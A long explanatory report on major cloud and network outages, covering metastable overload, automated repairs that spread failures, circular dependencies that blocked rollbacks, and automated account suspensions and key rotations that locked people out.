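Suppose the engineers act one minute after the slowdown ends, when about 30,000 requests are waiting. They let in 300 new requests a second and permanently reject the rest. With retries, 600 requests arrive each second and the queue shrinks by 400. After a little over a minute, clients get answers within two seconds and the retries stop. The engineers can then gradually let everyone back.

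Adding capacity would also work, but the server would need to handle over 1,400 requests a second, twice its normal load. During the AWS outage, engineers could not count on getting new servers. Restarting the server would be enough in this example, because it empties the queue and clients give up after one retry. If millions of clients keep retrying until they get through, the queue can fill again as soon as the server returns.

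Facebook's engineers cut load in 2010 by turning off the whole site. AWS's engineers limited incoming work and used restarts. Both decisions are hard to make because they require turning away more customers, or stopping more work, when the service is already failing.

#### How common it is

Huang and colleagues found 21 likely metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers cut load directly in more than 55% of them. About 45% of the triggers were hidden software bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty settings, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days.

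The sample does not show what share of all outages are metastable, because the researchers looked for signs of a self-sustaining overload. They often relied on reports with little detail and marked some cases as only plausible. They found that metastable failures caused at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade, which is their most useful figure on frequency. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger, because they reproduced different kinds of metastable failure in three test applications.

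Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people who work on control systems, health care and operations research already knew of such problems. Such problems are still hard to find in advance. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that a large system has too many possible combinations of conditions to test unless engineers first narrow them down.

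### AWS storage, April 2011

An earlier AWS outage involved automation that protected data by copying it. Elastic Block Store, the company's virtual disk service, keeps copies of each disk on different storage servers. If a server loses contact with the server holding the other copy, it looks for free space elsewhere and makes a new copy. During this process, which AWS calls re-mirroring, the customer cannot use the disk, because a change might reach one copy and not another.

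On April 21, 2011, engineers upgrading the network in Northern Virginia sent traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it. Many storage servers lost contact at the same time with the servers that held copies of their data. When engineers restored the network, the storage servers all began searching for space to make new copies. The free space soon ran out, and the servers that hadn't found any kept searching, with their disks frozen. In most cases the original copies still existed, so much of the copying was unnecessary.

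The stuck servers also tied up the storage control plane, which served the whole region, so customers elsewhere in it had trouble creating disks. Engineers had to cut the affected servers off from the control plane, stop the search for space and bring in more storage equipment. Reversing the network mistake had started the rush for space. Huang and colleagues list retries as the reason the outage continued and put its length at 66.7 hours.

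### Azure, February 2012

On leap day in 2012, a date bug caused Microsoft's Azure cloud service to treat working servers as broken. A small program in each new virtual machine (a rented server that runs on shared hardware) created a security certificate valid for one year. It calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year, which on leap day gave February 29, 2013. That date doesn't exist, so the program stopped.

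Software on the physical server waited 25 minutes for the program to respond, then rebuilt the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures, it reported the hardware as faulty. Azure then recreated all of that server's virtual machines on other servers, a process Microsoft called service healing. The recreated machines hit the same bug, and Azure classed their new servers as faulty too. The hardware was sound, so service healing was moving customers' programs unnecessarily and spreading the failure.

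Microsoft had planned for a bug that might spread this way. When too many servers in a cluster appeared faulty, Azure stopped its automatic repairs and left the rest to people. Some clusters were installing an update at the time, so they hit the bug immediately and reached the limit after 75 minutes, or three waits of 25 minutes. The limit kept the repair system from taking down more servers, though it did not fix the bug.

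### Exchange Online, November 2026

Microsoft's Exchange Online, which provides email to businesses, failed around the world on November 12, 2026. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the gateways, the servers through which users reach Exchange. It was specific to the Exchange configuration and made gateways stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of gateways, the remaining ones had taken on traffic from Microsoft's chat and meeting service, Teams, and North American use was at its peak. The gateways should have been able to handle the combined load. As some stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic to the others, and the added load exposed those to the same defect.

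Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) adds details from a statement by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. The defect had gone unnoticed since July because it did not appear on the servers Microsoft used for load tests, which were less powerful and had fewer processor cores. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was already out of service, so each remaining gateway had to carry up to 16% more traffic. More than 80% of the gateways eventually stopped responding. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain such failures, but they did not stop this one.

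Infoblox also analyzed traffic from many broadband providers, which gives a view of the outage independent of Microsoft's account. Exchange traffic collapsed at 17:35 UTC and was down 84% an hour later. Phones and email programs kept retrying, which pushed connection attempts to as much as 68% above normal for the time of day, while responses fell to about 73% below normal. According to Lamanna, waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the gateways that came back, and they failed again. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for so many unresponsive gateways at once.

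The traffic began to recover at about 11:20 UTC the next day, as Microsoft's fix took effect. Engineers applied it to large blocks of equipment at once, sometimes more than half a region, presumably so that enough gateways would return together to handle the waiting users. Microsoft's final report gives a longer outage, from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 UTC on November 13, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. That figure includes partial and intermittent problems, which probably explains most of the difference.

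Failover also helped Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive that day by moving them to other gateways, where they kept close to their usual traffic. Exchange had no other gateways to move to. But Teams had been on the Exchange gateways only because of a failover about fifteen hours earlier, which had added to the load that triggered the defect.

### Repairs designed for one fault at a time

Most of these repairs are sensible responses to a single fault. When a disk loses its second copy, making a new one protects the customer's data. Moving work off a broken server or gateway keeps the service running, and retrying a lost request usually succeeds. Companies use these routines because, on ordinary days, they work without anyone noticing.

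Automatic repairs can do harm when many faults occur together, partly because the repairs draw on the same reserve. AWS's storage servers had enough free space to replace a few lost copies, but not thousands. Microsoft's remaining gateways could take over from a few failed ones, but not from most of them. In the lease system, the scarce resource was processing time, and failed attempts also used it up.

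Simultaneous faults are also more likely to have a common cause, so a replacement may have the same problem as the original. Azure's recreated virtual machines had the same date bug. In the 2025 AWS outage, a new server replacing one that lacked network settings would have had to wait in the same backlog to receive them.

A repair program that monitors one machine has no data on how many others are failing, so it responds the same way whether the number is one or ten thousand. An operator who saw ten thousand servers fail within an hour would suspect the network or a recent change before the hardware. Azure built some of that judgment into its software with its limit on faulty servers. After the 2025 outage, AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove during failover.

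The empty DynamoDB record doesn't fit this explanation. Two Enactors and an unlucky delay caused it, with no wave of faults beforehand, so a limit on the number of repairs would not have prevented it. Such limits can also delay necessary repairs. If a data center loses power, thousands of servers really have failed, and the right response is to move their work elsewhere quickly.

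## What stops engineers from reversing a bad change?

At 3:16 PM Pacific time on December 11, 2024, OpenAI's engineers identified the change that was causing errors in ChatGPT, just as users began to see them. Reversing a change is usually quick, and OpenAI had tools for it, but the last of its systems did not recover until 7:38 PM, more than four hours later. Engineers at Google, Facebook and Cloudflare have also struggled to undo bad changes, for reasons that only partly overlap.

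### OpenAI, December 2024

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, each a group of machines with its own control plane. It installed a telemetry service to collect better data on those control planes. According to OpenAI, the service's settings made every machine in a cluster send requests to the control plane that took more computation as the cluster grew.

This makes load rise steeply with cluster size. A cluster with ten times as many machines gets ten times as many requests, and each takes about ten times as much work, so the load is about a hundred times as high. OpenAI had tried the program on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, but it overwhelmed the control plane in most of the large clusters. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, explains why such requests can take so much work. A telemetry program may need only a list of what is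 running on its own machine, but Kubernetes does not index its records by machine, so the control plane reads the list for the whole cluster and discards most of it.

The damage took a while to show. Programs in a cluster find each other through DNS, and OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent DNS answers, which expired over about 20 minutes. Until then, programs could still find each other after their control plane failed. OpenAI was monitoring its services during the rollout but didn't watch the clusters underneath closely enough, so the installation continued.

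| Time (PST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 PM | Installation begins across the clusters |
| 3:13 PM | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 PM | Customers begin to see errors; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 PM | Installation reaches the last clusters |
| 3:27 PM | Engineers begin moving traffic to healthy clusters |
| 3:40 PM | Disruption peaks |
| 4:36 PM | First cluster recovers |
| 7:38 PM | All clusters have recovered |

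When the copies expired, DNS servers had to answer many more requests, which put yet more load on the control plane.

To remove the telemetry service, engineers had to send a command through the control plane, which was too busy to respond. They tried three things at once. They made clusters smaller so that fewer machines were sending requests, blocked network access to the control plane's administrative functions to keep out new resource-heavy requests, and gave the control plane more computing power to work through the requests already waiting. These measures restored enough control to delete the service. Some clusters then stayed slow because many services were downloading what they needed to restart at the same time.

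OpenAI wrote that the repair was very slow "because of the locked out effect". Cutting load and adding capacity are also the remedies for a metastable failure, but here the original trigger was still running. Engineers had to relieve the overload before they could reach it, and they had no prepared way to do so. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* points out that any of the three measures could have made the outage worse, and that engineers could not know in advance whether they would.

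Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, disputes part of OpenAI's explanation. Kubernetes DNS servers can answer from memory while the control plane is down, and need the control plane only when they start. At Render in January 2022, engineers rebooted control plane machines that also ran the DNS servers, and the DNS servers could not start again. Mauskop suspects, from outside the company, that something similar happened at OpenAI. Render's later experience supports his advice to run DNS servers and the control plane on separate machines. In May 2024 a telemetry service overloaded several of Render's control planes, but customers' programs kept running because the DNS servers had been moved to other machines. The same arrangement might have kept ChatGPT working while OpenAI's engineers tried to regain access to their control plane, though it would not have restored the control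 plane itself.

### Google, June 2019

Google uses automation to clear machines for maintenance, such as work on the power supply. The automation moves each program to another machine or stops it until the work is over. Some of these programs form the control plane of Google's network. Google runs several independent groups of them in each location so that it can lose one without harm.

Google Cloud (2019) traced its June 2 outage to two wrong settings and a bug. One setting made the automation stop the network control programs during maintenance. The other made all the groups of these programs eligible for the same rare type of maintenance. Either setting would normally have been harmless, but the bug let the automation stop several groups at once, even in different locations.

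Maintenance began in one location at 11:45 AM Pacific time, but the automation stopped network control programs in several locations. Google had designed the network to keep running for a while without these programs, and it did for a few minutes before routers withdrew the routes between some locations. Treynor Sloss (2019) reports in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* that the affected regions lost more than half of their network capacity.

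Engineers got an alert within two minutes, but their tools had to compete with customers' traffic for the network's remaining capacity. Google had backup plans, which included sending engineers to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less important traffic, but carrying them out took time. Congestion also disrupted the monitoring, so engineers could not easily tell which customers had lost service. They found the cause at 1:01 PM and stopped the maintenance automation.

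That did not bring the network back. Every copy of the network control programs in several locations had stopped, so their configuration data was lost too, and engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it. The new configuration started going out at 2:03 PM, capacity began to return at 3:19, and full service resumed at 4:10. Google said it would store the configuration so that it survives a complete stop, and expected this to make recovery about ten times faster.

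Treynor Sloss, a Google vice president, wrote the day after the outage that engineers had quickly identified the cause but that congestion had then slowed the repair. The fuller report, published three days later, is probably more accurate. It gives the diagnosis time as 76 minutes, which means that congestion delayed both the diagnosis and the repair.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's data centers communicate over a private network called the backbone. On October 4, 2021, a maintenance command meant to check the backbone's capacity disconnected the entire network. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through, according to Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a company spokesman had nothing to add to that post, so outsiders still don't know what the command or the bug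 was.

The company's DNS servers were in smaller facilities closer to users. Facebook had programmed them to withdraw their routes, the announcements other networks use to reach them, whenever they lost contact with the data centers. This health check is reasonable when one facility loses its connection, because users can go to another. With the backbone gone, every facility failed the check, so nobody on the internet could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

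Facebook's apps would probably have failed anyway without the data centers. The withdrawal of the DNS routes did more harm to the engineers, because many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages needed DNS. They could not reach the data centers over the normal network, and the out-of-band access, which is supposed to work independently of the network under repair, was also down. The company did not explain why.

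Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centers. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access, because Facebook designed both to resist intruders. The engineers had to get in before they could confirm the problem and reconnect the backbone.

Reports that employees' badges failed during the Facebook outage are credible, but it is less clear that the failures delayed the repair. SC Media, citing a New York Times reporter, said the repair teams could not get in because their electronic badges had stopped working, and this version has been widely repeated. The reporter's own article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, is less definite. It describes employees whose badges would not open offices and conference rooms, and security engineers who could not get to server areas. Separately, it mentions a small team that Facebook sent to a data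 center in Santa Clara, California, for a "manual reset". Facebook's own account does not mention badges and attributes the delay to the time needed to activate secure access procedures.

Engineers also could not turn everything back on at once. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded caches. Staff raised the load gradually, using their experience from rehearsing the loss of a whole region, though Facebook had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk by an engineering manager at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

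Facebook considered the strict security worth the slower recovery. That choice is defensible if such outages are rare, since attacks are a daily problem. The failure of the out-of-band access was a separate weakness, which this tradeoff does not explain.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network stands between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and filtering out attacks. One of its products uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists the traits to examine. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new version of the file, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines so they could respond to new kinds of bots.

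On November 18, 2025, at 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed permissions in a database. Cloudflare (2025) explained that the query used to build a file of traits then found some of the same information in two places and listed it twice. The file normally had about 60 traits but now had more than 200, which exceeded the limit of the software on Cloudflare's machines. The software crashed when it read the file, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

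The fault then came and went, because Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. Every five minutes the network might receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail. Engineers thought they might be under attack, since an internal fault would not usually behave this way. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on another company's equipment. Eventually every part of the database had the new permissions, so the network stayed down.

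Engineers began investigating at 11:32. They first tried to repair a storage service, but its errors were a symptom. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was responsible. Restoring an earlier version would not have been enough, because the query would have replaced it within minutes. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, then put an old one into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

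Engineers restored the old file instead of reversing the original change to the database permissions. Reversing the permissions would have meant waiting for a correct file, and restoring the old one was the fastest of several repairs they were working on in parallel. Cloudflare has since changed its software to keep using the previous file if it cannot read a new one.

Many of Cloudflare's customers also could not change their settings. The login page for its dashboard uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. Customers who were not already logged in could not log in from 11:30 to 13:10. Logins failed again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard. Customers who wanted to route traffic around Cloudflare during the outage might have needed the dashboard to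 do it.

Cloudflare (2025) had reported the same problem after an outage in June, when password logins to the dashboard failed because Turnstile was unavailable. Five months later the dependency was still there. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing such outages, acknowledges that the company's own security systems also kept employees from the tools they needed, both in November and in a shorter outage on December 5.

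### How repair tools come to depend on what they repair

In each of these outages, some part of the repair depended on the system that had failed. The arrows in the table mean "needed".

| Outage | Dependency chain | Time to find the cause | Time from cause to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Removing the telemetry service → control plane → computing capacity, which the telemetry service was using up | 3 minutes after the first alert | 4 hours 22 minutes |
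| Google, 2019 | Restarting network control → engineers' tools → network capacity → network control | 1 hour 16 minutes | 3 hours 9 minutes |
| Facebook, 2021 | Reconnecting the backbone → remote access and internal tools → data center network and DNS → backbone | Not published | Not published; the outage lasted about 6 hours |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Replacing the file → staff tools behind a login → Cloudflare's network → a file it could read | 2 hours 9 minutes | 53 minutes for most traffic |

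*Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, an article that draws on work at Google, compares a circular dependency to locking the keys inside a car. It describes these dependencies as most dangerous when they involve what engineers use to access and change a system. Two services can also depend on each other to start. For example, a program that assigns work to machines may keep its records in a storage system that needs the same program to assign it machines. Both can run well for years, but if they stop at the same time, neither can restart without the other.

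Companies rarely create these circular dependencies on purpose. In 2021, Atlassian ran the registry that held its packaged software on its deployment platform, which needed the registry to deploy and run programs. Each choice made sense separately. InfoQ (2026) reported that GitHub had found its deployment and repair tools could depend on the infrastructure they were supposed to repair, and had begun blocking such connections. Courtney Nash, whose incident database is described above, told SC Media after the Facebook outage that incidents commonly affect the tools needed to resolve them. None of these sources gives a rate, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

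Meta ran into this problem again even though it tracks dependencies to prevent it. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty release of the scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs in a cluster. The release shut down programs that should have kept running, including the database that held the scheduler's records, and the loss of that database stopped the scheduler. Engineers could not reverse the release in the usual way because that required a working scheduler. The database should have been under a separate, more basic scheduler, but at some point it had ended up under the ordinary one. Meta had released the change in stages, so it affected only one data center, and engineers could send users to others. They started a corrected scheduler with a tool built for when no scheduler is working, and then reversed the release normally.

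Engineers can look for circular dependencies by recording which services call each other and having a program search the resulting graph for loops. They can also arrange services in layers, with each service depending only on its own layer or those below, so that everything can start from the bottom up. These methods would probably catch Atlassian's circular dependency and Meta's misplaced database, but they would probably not have caught OpenAI's problem. OpenAI's telemetry service used up capacity that operators' commands also needed. A graph of calls does not show that kind of link, because the control plane did not depend on the telemetry service. Finding it requires a full-scale test in which someone tries to send a command to an overloaded control plane.

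### Four obstacles to a rollback

A circular dependency explains why engineers could not use their tools, but not all the delays. To reverse a change, engineers need a working tool, an accurate view of the system, a way to make the reversal last, and an earlier state to return to. Any one of these can be missing even when the others are in place.

OpenAI's engineers knew the cause within minutes, and the fix was a routine deletion, but the tool they needed to make it wasn't working. They spent almost the whole outage regaining access. When a tool is down, engineers can reduce the load on it, use another route or go to the equipment in person. The last two work only if someone has prepared them in advance.

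Engineers must identify a bad change before they can reverse it, and losing sight of the system delays this. Facebook's engineers lost many of their diagnostic tools, and Google's had to work with unreliable ones. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* describes a failure of a company's source code storage system that also took down the documentation server, so the engineer on duty could not read the repair instructions. Monitoring can also mislead engineers while it is still available. At OpenAI, stored DNS answers made broken clusters look healthy. Cloudflare's engineers could see their error rates, but the rates rose and fell in a way that suggested an attack.

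In a more recent case, on September 30, 2026, a surge of updates overloaded a control plane for Azure's networking services. An earlier change had already slowed the control plane. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), engineers paused the updates, moved traffic and tried to add capacity, which was hindered by problems in other services. None of this fully worked. More than three hours passed before they connected the overload to the earlier change. Once they began to reverse it, the outage was over in an hour. The rollback was easy, but finding the change to reverse took most of the time.

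When automation keeps regenerating a bad state, engineers can find and correct the fault, only to see it return. At Reddit, Puppet overrode a manual change, but it was enforcing a setting that engineers could have edited. Cloudflare's query generated a new file from the database each time, so there was no stored value to correct. Engineers had to trace the file to its source and stop the query before restoring a good copy. An engineer who restores a good file first may see the fix fail five minutes later and wrongly conclude that the file was not the problem.

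The old state may also be gone. Google's engineers could stop the maintenance automation, but they could not restore the earlier network configuration because it no longer existed. Microsoft had a different version of this problem on October 29, 2025, with Azure Front Door, a service that directs users to websites and applications. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that the service releases each configuration in stages, checks that servers are healthy, and saves a successful configuration as the "last known good" copy for automatic rollback. That day a faulty configuration passed every check because it crashed servers only later, during a clean-up step. By then it had spread worldwide and been saved as the "last known good" copy. The crashed servers also had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

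Microsoft has since made the checks wait until servers have fully processed a configuration, and engineers can now return to any earlier saved copy, not only the latest. These precautions slowed customers' own changes, which used to reach all servers in 5 to 10 minutes but took about 45 minutes right after the outage. Microsoft planned to speed them up again once it had added more safeguards. Saved copies did help in the outage of September 30, 2026. Some network gateways could not get their settings from the overloaded control plane, so after about 30 minutes they switched to locally stored ones and reconnected customers. This happened more than an hour before engineers found the cause.

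An earlier version may be unsafe to restore even if it is intact, as GitHub's engineers found in 2018 when their databases on the two coasts no longer matched. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, removing new software from some servers made the problem worse. A saved version is useful only if it still works with everything that has changed since, and engineers may have to judge whether it does during an outage, without some of their tools.

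## When have automated systems taken away people's access?

Railway, which hosts software for other businesses and developers, went offline on May 19, 2026, after an automated action at Google suspended its account with Google Cloud, where it rented part of its equipment. Railway has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). Railway's engineers found the cause within nine minutes of the first alarm, but they had no bad change to reverse, and only Google could restore the account.

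### Suspended accounts

#### Railway, May 2026

According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google suspended the company by mistake and without warning, in an action that affected many accounts. The trigger is unclear. TechRadar mentions suspicious activity, but Railway's report does not, and Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered the case.

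Railway's monitoring triggered an alert at 22:10 UTC, and engineers discovered the suspension at 22:19. The report dates the suspension to 22:20, which must be slightly wrong. At 22:22 the engineers filed an urgent support ticket and contacted their account manager at Google. Google restored access at 22:29, so the company was locked out for roughly 20 minutes.

The outage lasted about eight hours. The suspension had stopped Railway's rented servers and cut off their disks, and lifting it did not restore them. The last disks came back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30, and engineers then restored the remaining services layer by layer. Railway also ran customers' programs on its own machines and on AWS, where the suspension had no direct effect. But the servers that directed visitors to those programs got their routes from a control plane at Google. Their saved copies of the routes began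 to expire at 22:35, and eventually nobody could reach any program on Railway. The suspension also locked Railway's customers out of the dashboard.

Railway had spread its databases across several groups of Google data centers, which protects against a fire or a power cut, but all of them were under a single account. The company has since made plans to spread the databases across AWS and its own hardware as well.

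During the recovery, Railway's systems sent GitHub a burst of requests because they had lost their cached data. GitHub's automated protection limited those requests, so for a time some users could not log in or build their software.

#### Microsoft's driver program, 2026

Google apparently suspended Railway in error. Microsoft suspended software developers under a published rule, and the developers' main difficulty was finding someone who could lift the suspensions.

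The rule concerned drivers, programs that work at the deepest level of Windows, often to control hardware. Current versions of Windows accept only signed drivers, and developers get them signed through a Microsoft account. *Action Required* (NatachaC, 2025), a notice on Microsoft's site, announced that developers who had not verified their identity since April 2024 would have to do so within 30 days of a request, or Microsoft would suspend them. Windows Central's *The fastest path towards reinstatement* describes the check as a defense against criminals, who could do great damage with a signed driver.

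Two of the suspended developers maintain widely used security software. One of them, Mounir Idrassi, who maintains the disk encryption program VeraCrypt, lost his account in mid-January 2026. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft notified him by automated message that he had failed verification and could not appeal. He tried several ways of contacting the company and got only automated replies.

Jason Donenfeld, who created the private networking software WireGuard, discovered that Microsoft had suspended his account when he tried to submit a new driver. According to heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard*, he proved his identity at once, but reinstatement also required an appeal. Appealing required a support ticket, which he couldn't file from a suspended account. He found a way around this through Azure, and Microsoft then told him that the appeal could take up to 60 days. Donenfeld pointed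 out that if someone had found a serious security hole in the meantime, he could not have sent Windows users a fix.

Donenfeld mentioned the suspension in an online comment in April and later that day on Twitter. In *WireGuardNT v0.11 and WireGuard for Windows v0.6 Released*, Donenfeld (2026) told his users that the discussion caught Microsoft's attention and that the company unblocked the account a day later. He blamed bureaucratic processes "getting a bit out of hand", not malice. Microsoft contacted Idrassi at about the same time, nearly three months after he lost his account.

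Microsoft said it had sent emails and displayed banners and reminders. heise online suggests that people who write only software may have ignored the messages because they were about the Windows Hardware Program. On April 13, Microsoft added a temporary, faster route to reinstatement, which still began with a support case.

Less prominent developers had similar trouble. One commented under Microsoft's notice that the verification page had no button to start the check, and that getting back in took five days. Another wrote in a forum thread, *Locked out of Microsoft Partner Center driver submission page*, that they reached a support worker only by presenting the problem as a login issue. On June 22, Friedler (2026) reported in *Hardware Developer Program dashboard* that Microsoft's site listed his organization as verified but still denied it access. These individual complaints don't show how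 many developers had the problem, but they suggest that publicity contributed a lot to Donenfeld's quick reinstatement.

#### Cloudflare, February 2025

Cloudflare's staff lost control of one of their own services on February 6, 2025, after a colleague used an enforcement tool on the wrong target. The employee was responding to a report of a phishing site hosted on R2, Cloudflare's file storage service. Instead of disabling that site, the employee disabled the R2 Gateway, which handles every request to R2. Cloudflare (2025) explained that it had not configured its abuse systems to recognize its own accounts and block such actions against them.

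The employee took the action at 08:12 UTC, and engineers traced the outage to it at 08:42. Four minutes later they tried to turn the gateway back on but could not, because their administration tool relied on R2 and they had no direct control for reversing the action. They turned to an operations team with deeper access to the system, which began the repair at 08:57, and R2 recovered at 09:13. The outage lasted 59 minutes, slightly more than half of them after the diagnosis.

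Cloudflare then blocked such actions against its internal accounts and removed the option from the abuse team's screen until it had better safeguards. It also planned to require a second person's approval for unusual actions. That should prevent some mistakes but may leave some malicious sites online a little longer.

### Changed keys and permissions

#### Azure Government, December 2025

Programs identify themselves to each other with keys, which are long secret codes. Security teams regularly replace, or rotate, these keys so that a stolen one does not work for long. To rotate a key safely, engineers switch every program to a second key before replacing the first. If they replace a key while programs are still using it, those programs lose access.

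An automatic key rotation took away people's access to Azure Resource Manager, the gateway for commands that manage Azure services. The gateway uses a key to read authorization policies from a database, then uses those policies to decide whether to allow each command. Microsoft intended to rotate the key by hand, but it had put the database under an automatic key management system and left automatic rotation on by mistake. The rotation timer had been running since February 2025, and on December 8 the system replaced the key while the gateway was still using it. The gateway could no longer read the policies, so it could not check anyone's permissions.

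From 11:04 AM to 2:13 PM Eastern time, customers in every region of Azure Government, a separate cloud for US government work, had trouble managing their services. The website and command-line tools both sent commands through the gateway, so switching between them did not help. Microsoft told customers that they could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the effects.

The same fault had already disrupted Azure's separate cloud in China, starting about seven hours earlier and lasting more than nine hours. Engineers there had identified the faulty rotation more than five hours before Azure Government's customers noticed a problem. They discussed the risk to other clouds, but Microsoft said they did not understand the rotation well enough to prevent a second outage. According to Microsoft, the two rotations happened about three hours apart. It does not explain why their effects began about seven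 hours apart.

Microsoft has since paused automatic key rotation in this system until it can detect which keys are in use. The pause prevents a repeat, but it could let a stolen key work for longer.

Azure AD, Microsoft's login service, had a related failure in March 2021. Microsoft's *Notification* explains that an automated system regularly removed keys no longer in use. Engineers had marked one key "retain" because they needed it for a migration, but a bug caused the system to ignore the mark. Unlike Reddit's engineers in 2016, Microsoft's had recorded their exception where the automation was supposed to check for it.

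Rotating keys by hand can also cut off access. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, describes how engineers rotating R2's credentials sent the new ones to the wrong environment. For an hour and seven minutes, customers could not save anything to R2, and about 35% of attempts to read from it failed.

#### GitHub, February 2026

GitHub rents virtual machines from Azure to run its customers' automated tests and software builds. On February 2, 2026, GitHub could not create, delete or reset these machines, although its engineers' accounts were valid.

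The cause was a security job that Microsoft ran repeatedly to turn off anonymous access to stored files. Anonymous access lets anyone download a file without logging in, and companies often leave it on by accident. Microsoft needed it on for these files, which included packages that many virtual machines download during setup. A data synchronization problem led the job to target the storage accounts holding them. Microsoft had introduced the job one region at a time, but the fault quickly extended it to all regions. GitHub noted in a later post that it usually responds to trouble in one region by moving work to another, which would not have helped this time.

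GitHub (2026) reported that the machines were unavailable from 18:35 to 22:20 UTC and that the last type of machine recovered at 00:30 the next day. Microsoft's timeline starts at 19:46, more than an hour after GitHub's. Microsoft disabled the job at 21:18 and began restoring access more widely at 21:50. GitHub said it was working with its provider on response and engagement times, which suggests that it found the provider slow to respond.

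When access returned, a surge of delayed work overwhelmed a service in two regions that gives programs their credentials. Engineers added capacity twice, but retries used it up each time. They then removed all traffic and let it back gradually, as Facebook had done in 2010, and the service recovered at 06:05. Reversing the wrongful restriction had caused another loss of access, which lasted about six hours.

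### Optus's routers, November 2023

Equipment can also cut itself off to avoid damage or overload. Facebook's DNS servers cut themselves off in 2021 when they lost contact with the company's data centers. In 2023, about 90 routers disconnected themselves from the network of Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company.

*The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate inquiry's report, describes how Optus's routers disconnected from its core network at 4:05 AM on November 8, 2023. Optus's parent company, Singtel, was upgrading software at an internet exchange, so traffic moved to another link with different settings. A large set of changes to routing information then spread through Optus's network. The changes exceeded the routers' preset limit on how much of this information they would accept, which triggered the disconnection.

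A limit like this is sensible for a single router, because too much routing information could exhaust its memory. Optus also had spare connections in case a router failed, but the routers on those connections had the same limit. Optus said the limits were default settings, according to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, the chief executive, told senators that her team had not known about the failsafe. Reuters' *Australian telco Optus tells lawmakers it had no plan to address total* (2023) reports that Optus had recently rehearsed losing its routers in entire states, but not a nationwide shutdown, because it trusted its alternative connections.

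Optus first attributed the outage to routing changes from an outside network. After Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause, Optus told the inquiry that the upgrade had triggered the outage but the root cause was the configuration of Optus's own routers. The later explanation is more convincing because other upgrades will also divert traffic, and a network has to cope with that. Bayer Rosmarin conceded this, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

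Engineers began a hard reboot at 10:30 AM, more than six hours after the failure, and had to restart around 100 devices at 14 locations. Optus declared the outage over at 4:00 PM. It had affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers.

The outage also prevented at least 2,697 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. Optus had originally told the Senate that the figure was 229. The emergency service itself was working normally, and a phone that loses its own network should use another company's for an emergency call. Optus's 4G and 5G towers shut down automatically, which should have sent phones to other networks, but some 3G towers kept transmitting even though they could not carry calls. Optus suggested that some phones stayed with those towers instead of trying another network, and experts advising a government review agreed. These callers would have been safer if the 3G towers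 had shut down too.

Optus has reconfigured its network to stop such large routing changes from spreading. The government review, led by the former regulator Richard Bean, recommended requiring phone companies to have remote access to their network management tools when the core network is down. The Australian Department of Infrastructure lists all 18 of the review's recommendations as accepted.

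### Fast revocation and wrongful lockout

Cutting off access quickly gives an intruder less time to do damage, but it also gives the company less time to notice that it has the wrong person. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub CTO’s post on availability* (2026) uses GitHub's February outage to illustrate this conflict between reliability work, which is meant to give access to the people who should have it, and security work, which is meant to deny it to everyone else.

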